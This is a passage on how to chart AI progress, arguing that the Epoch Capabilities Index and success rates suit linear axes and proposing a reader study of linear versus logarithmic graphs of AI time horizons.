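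The zero of the Epoch Capabilities Index is arbitrary, so its scores belong on a linear axis, which can start at any value. Success rates also belong on a linear axis in a publication for general readers, because a logarithmic axis would compress the gains near 100%.

Nobody appears to have tested how readers interpret graphs of AI progress, and the COVID-19 results may not apply to them. People saw epidemic curves every day in 2020 and understood what a count of deaths meant, but many have never heard of a time horizon. A test could show people the same time horizons up to 2025 on one axis or the other and ask which year added more hours, which year had the larger growth factor, and what the horizon would be a year later. Researchers could check the last answer against the 2026 measurements, though these have wide margins of error.
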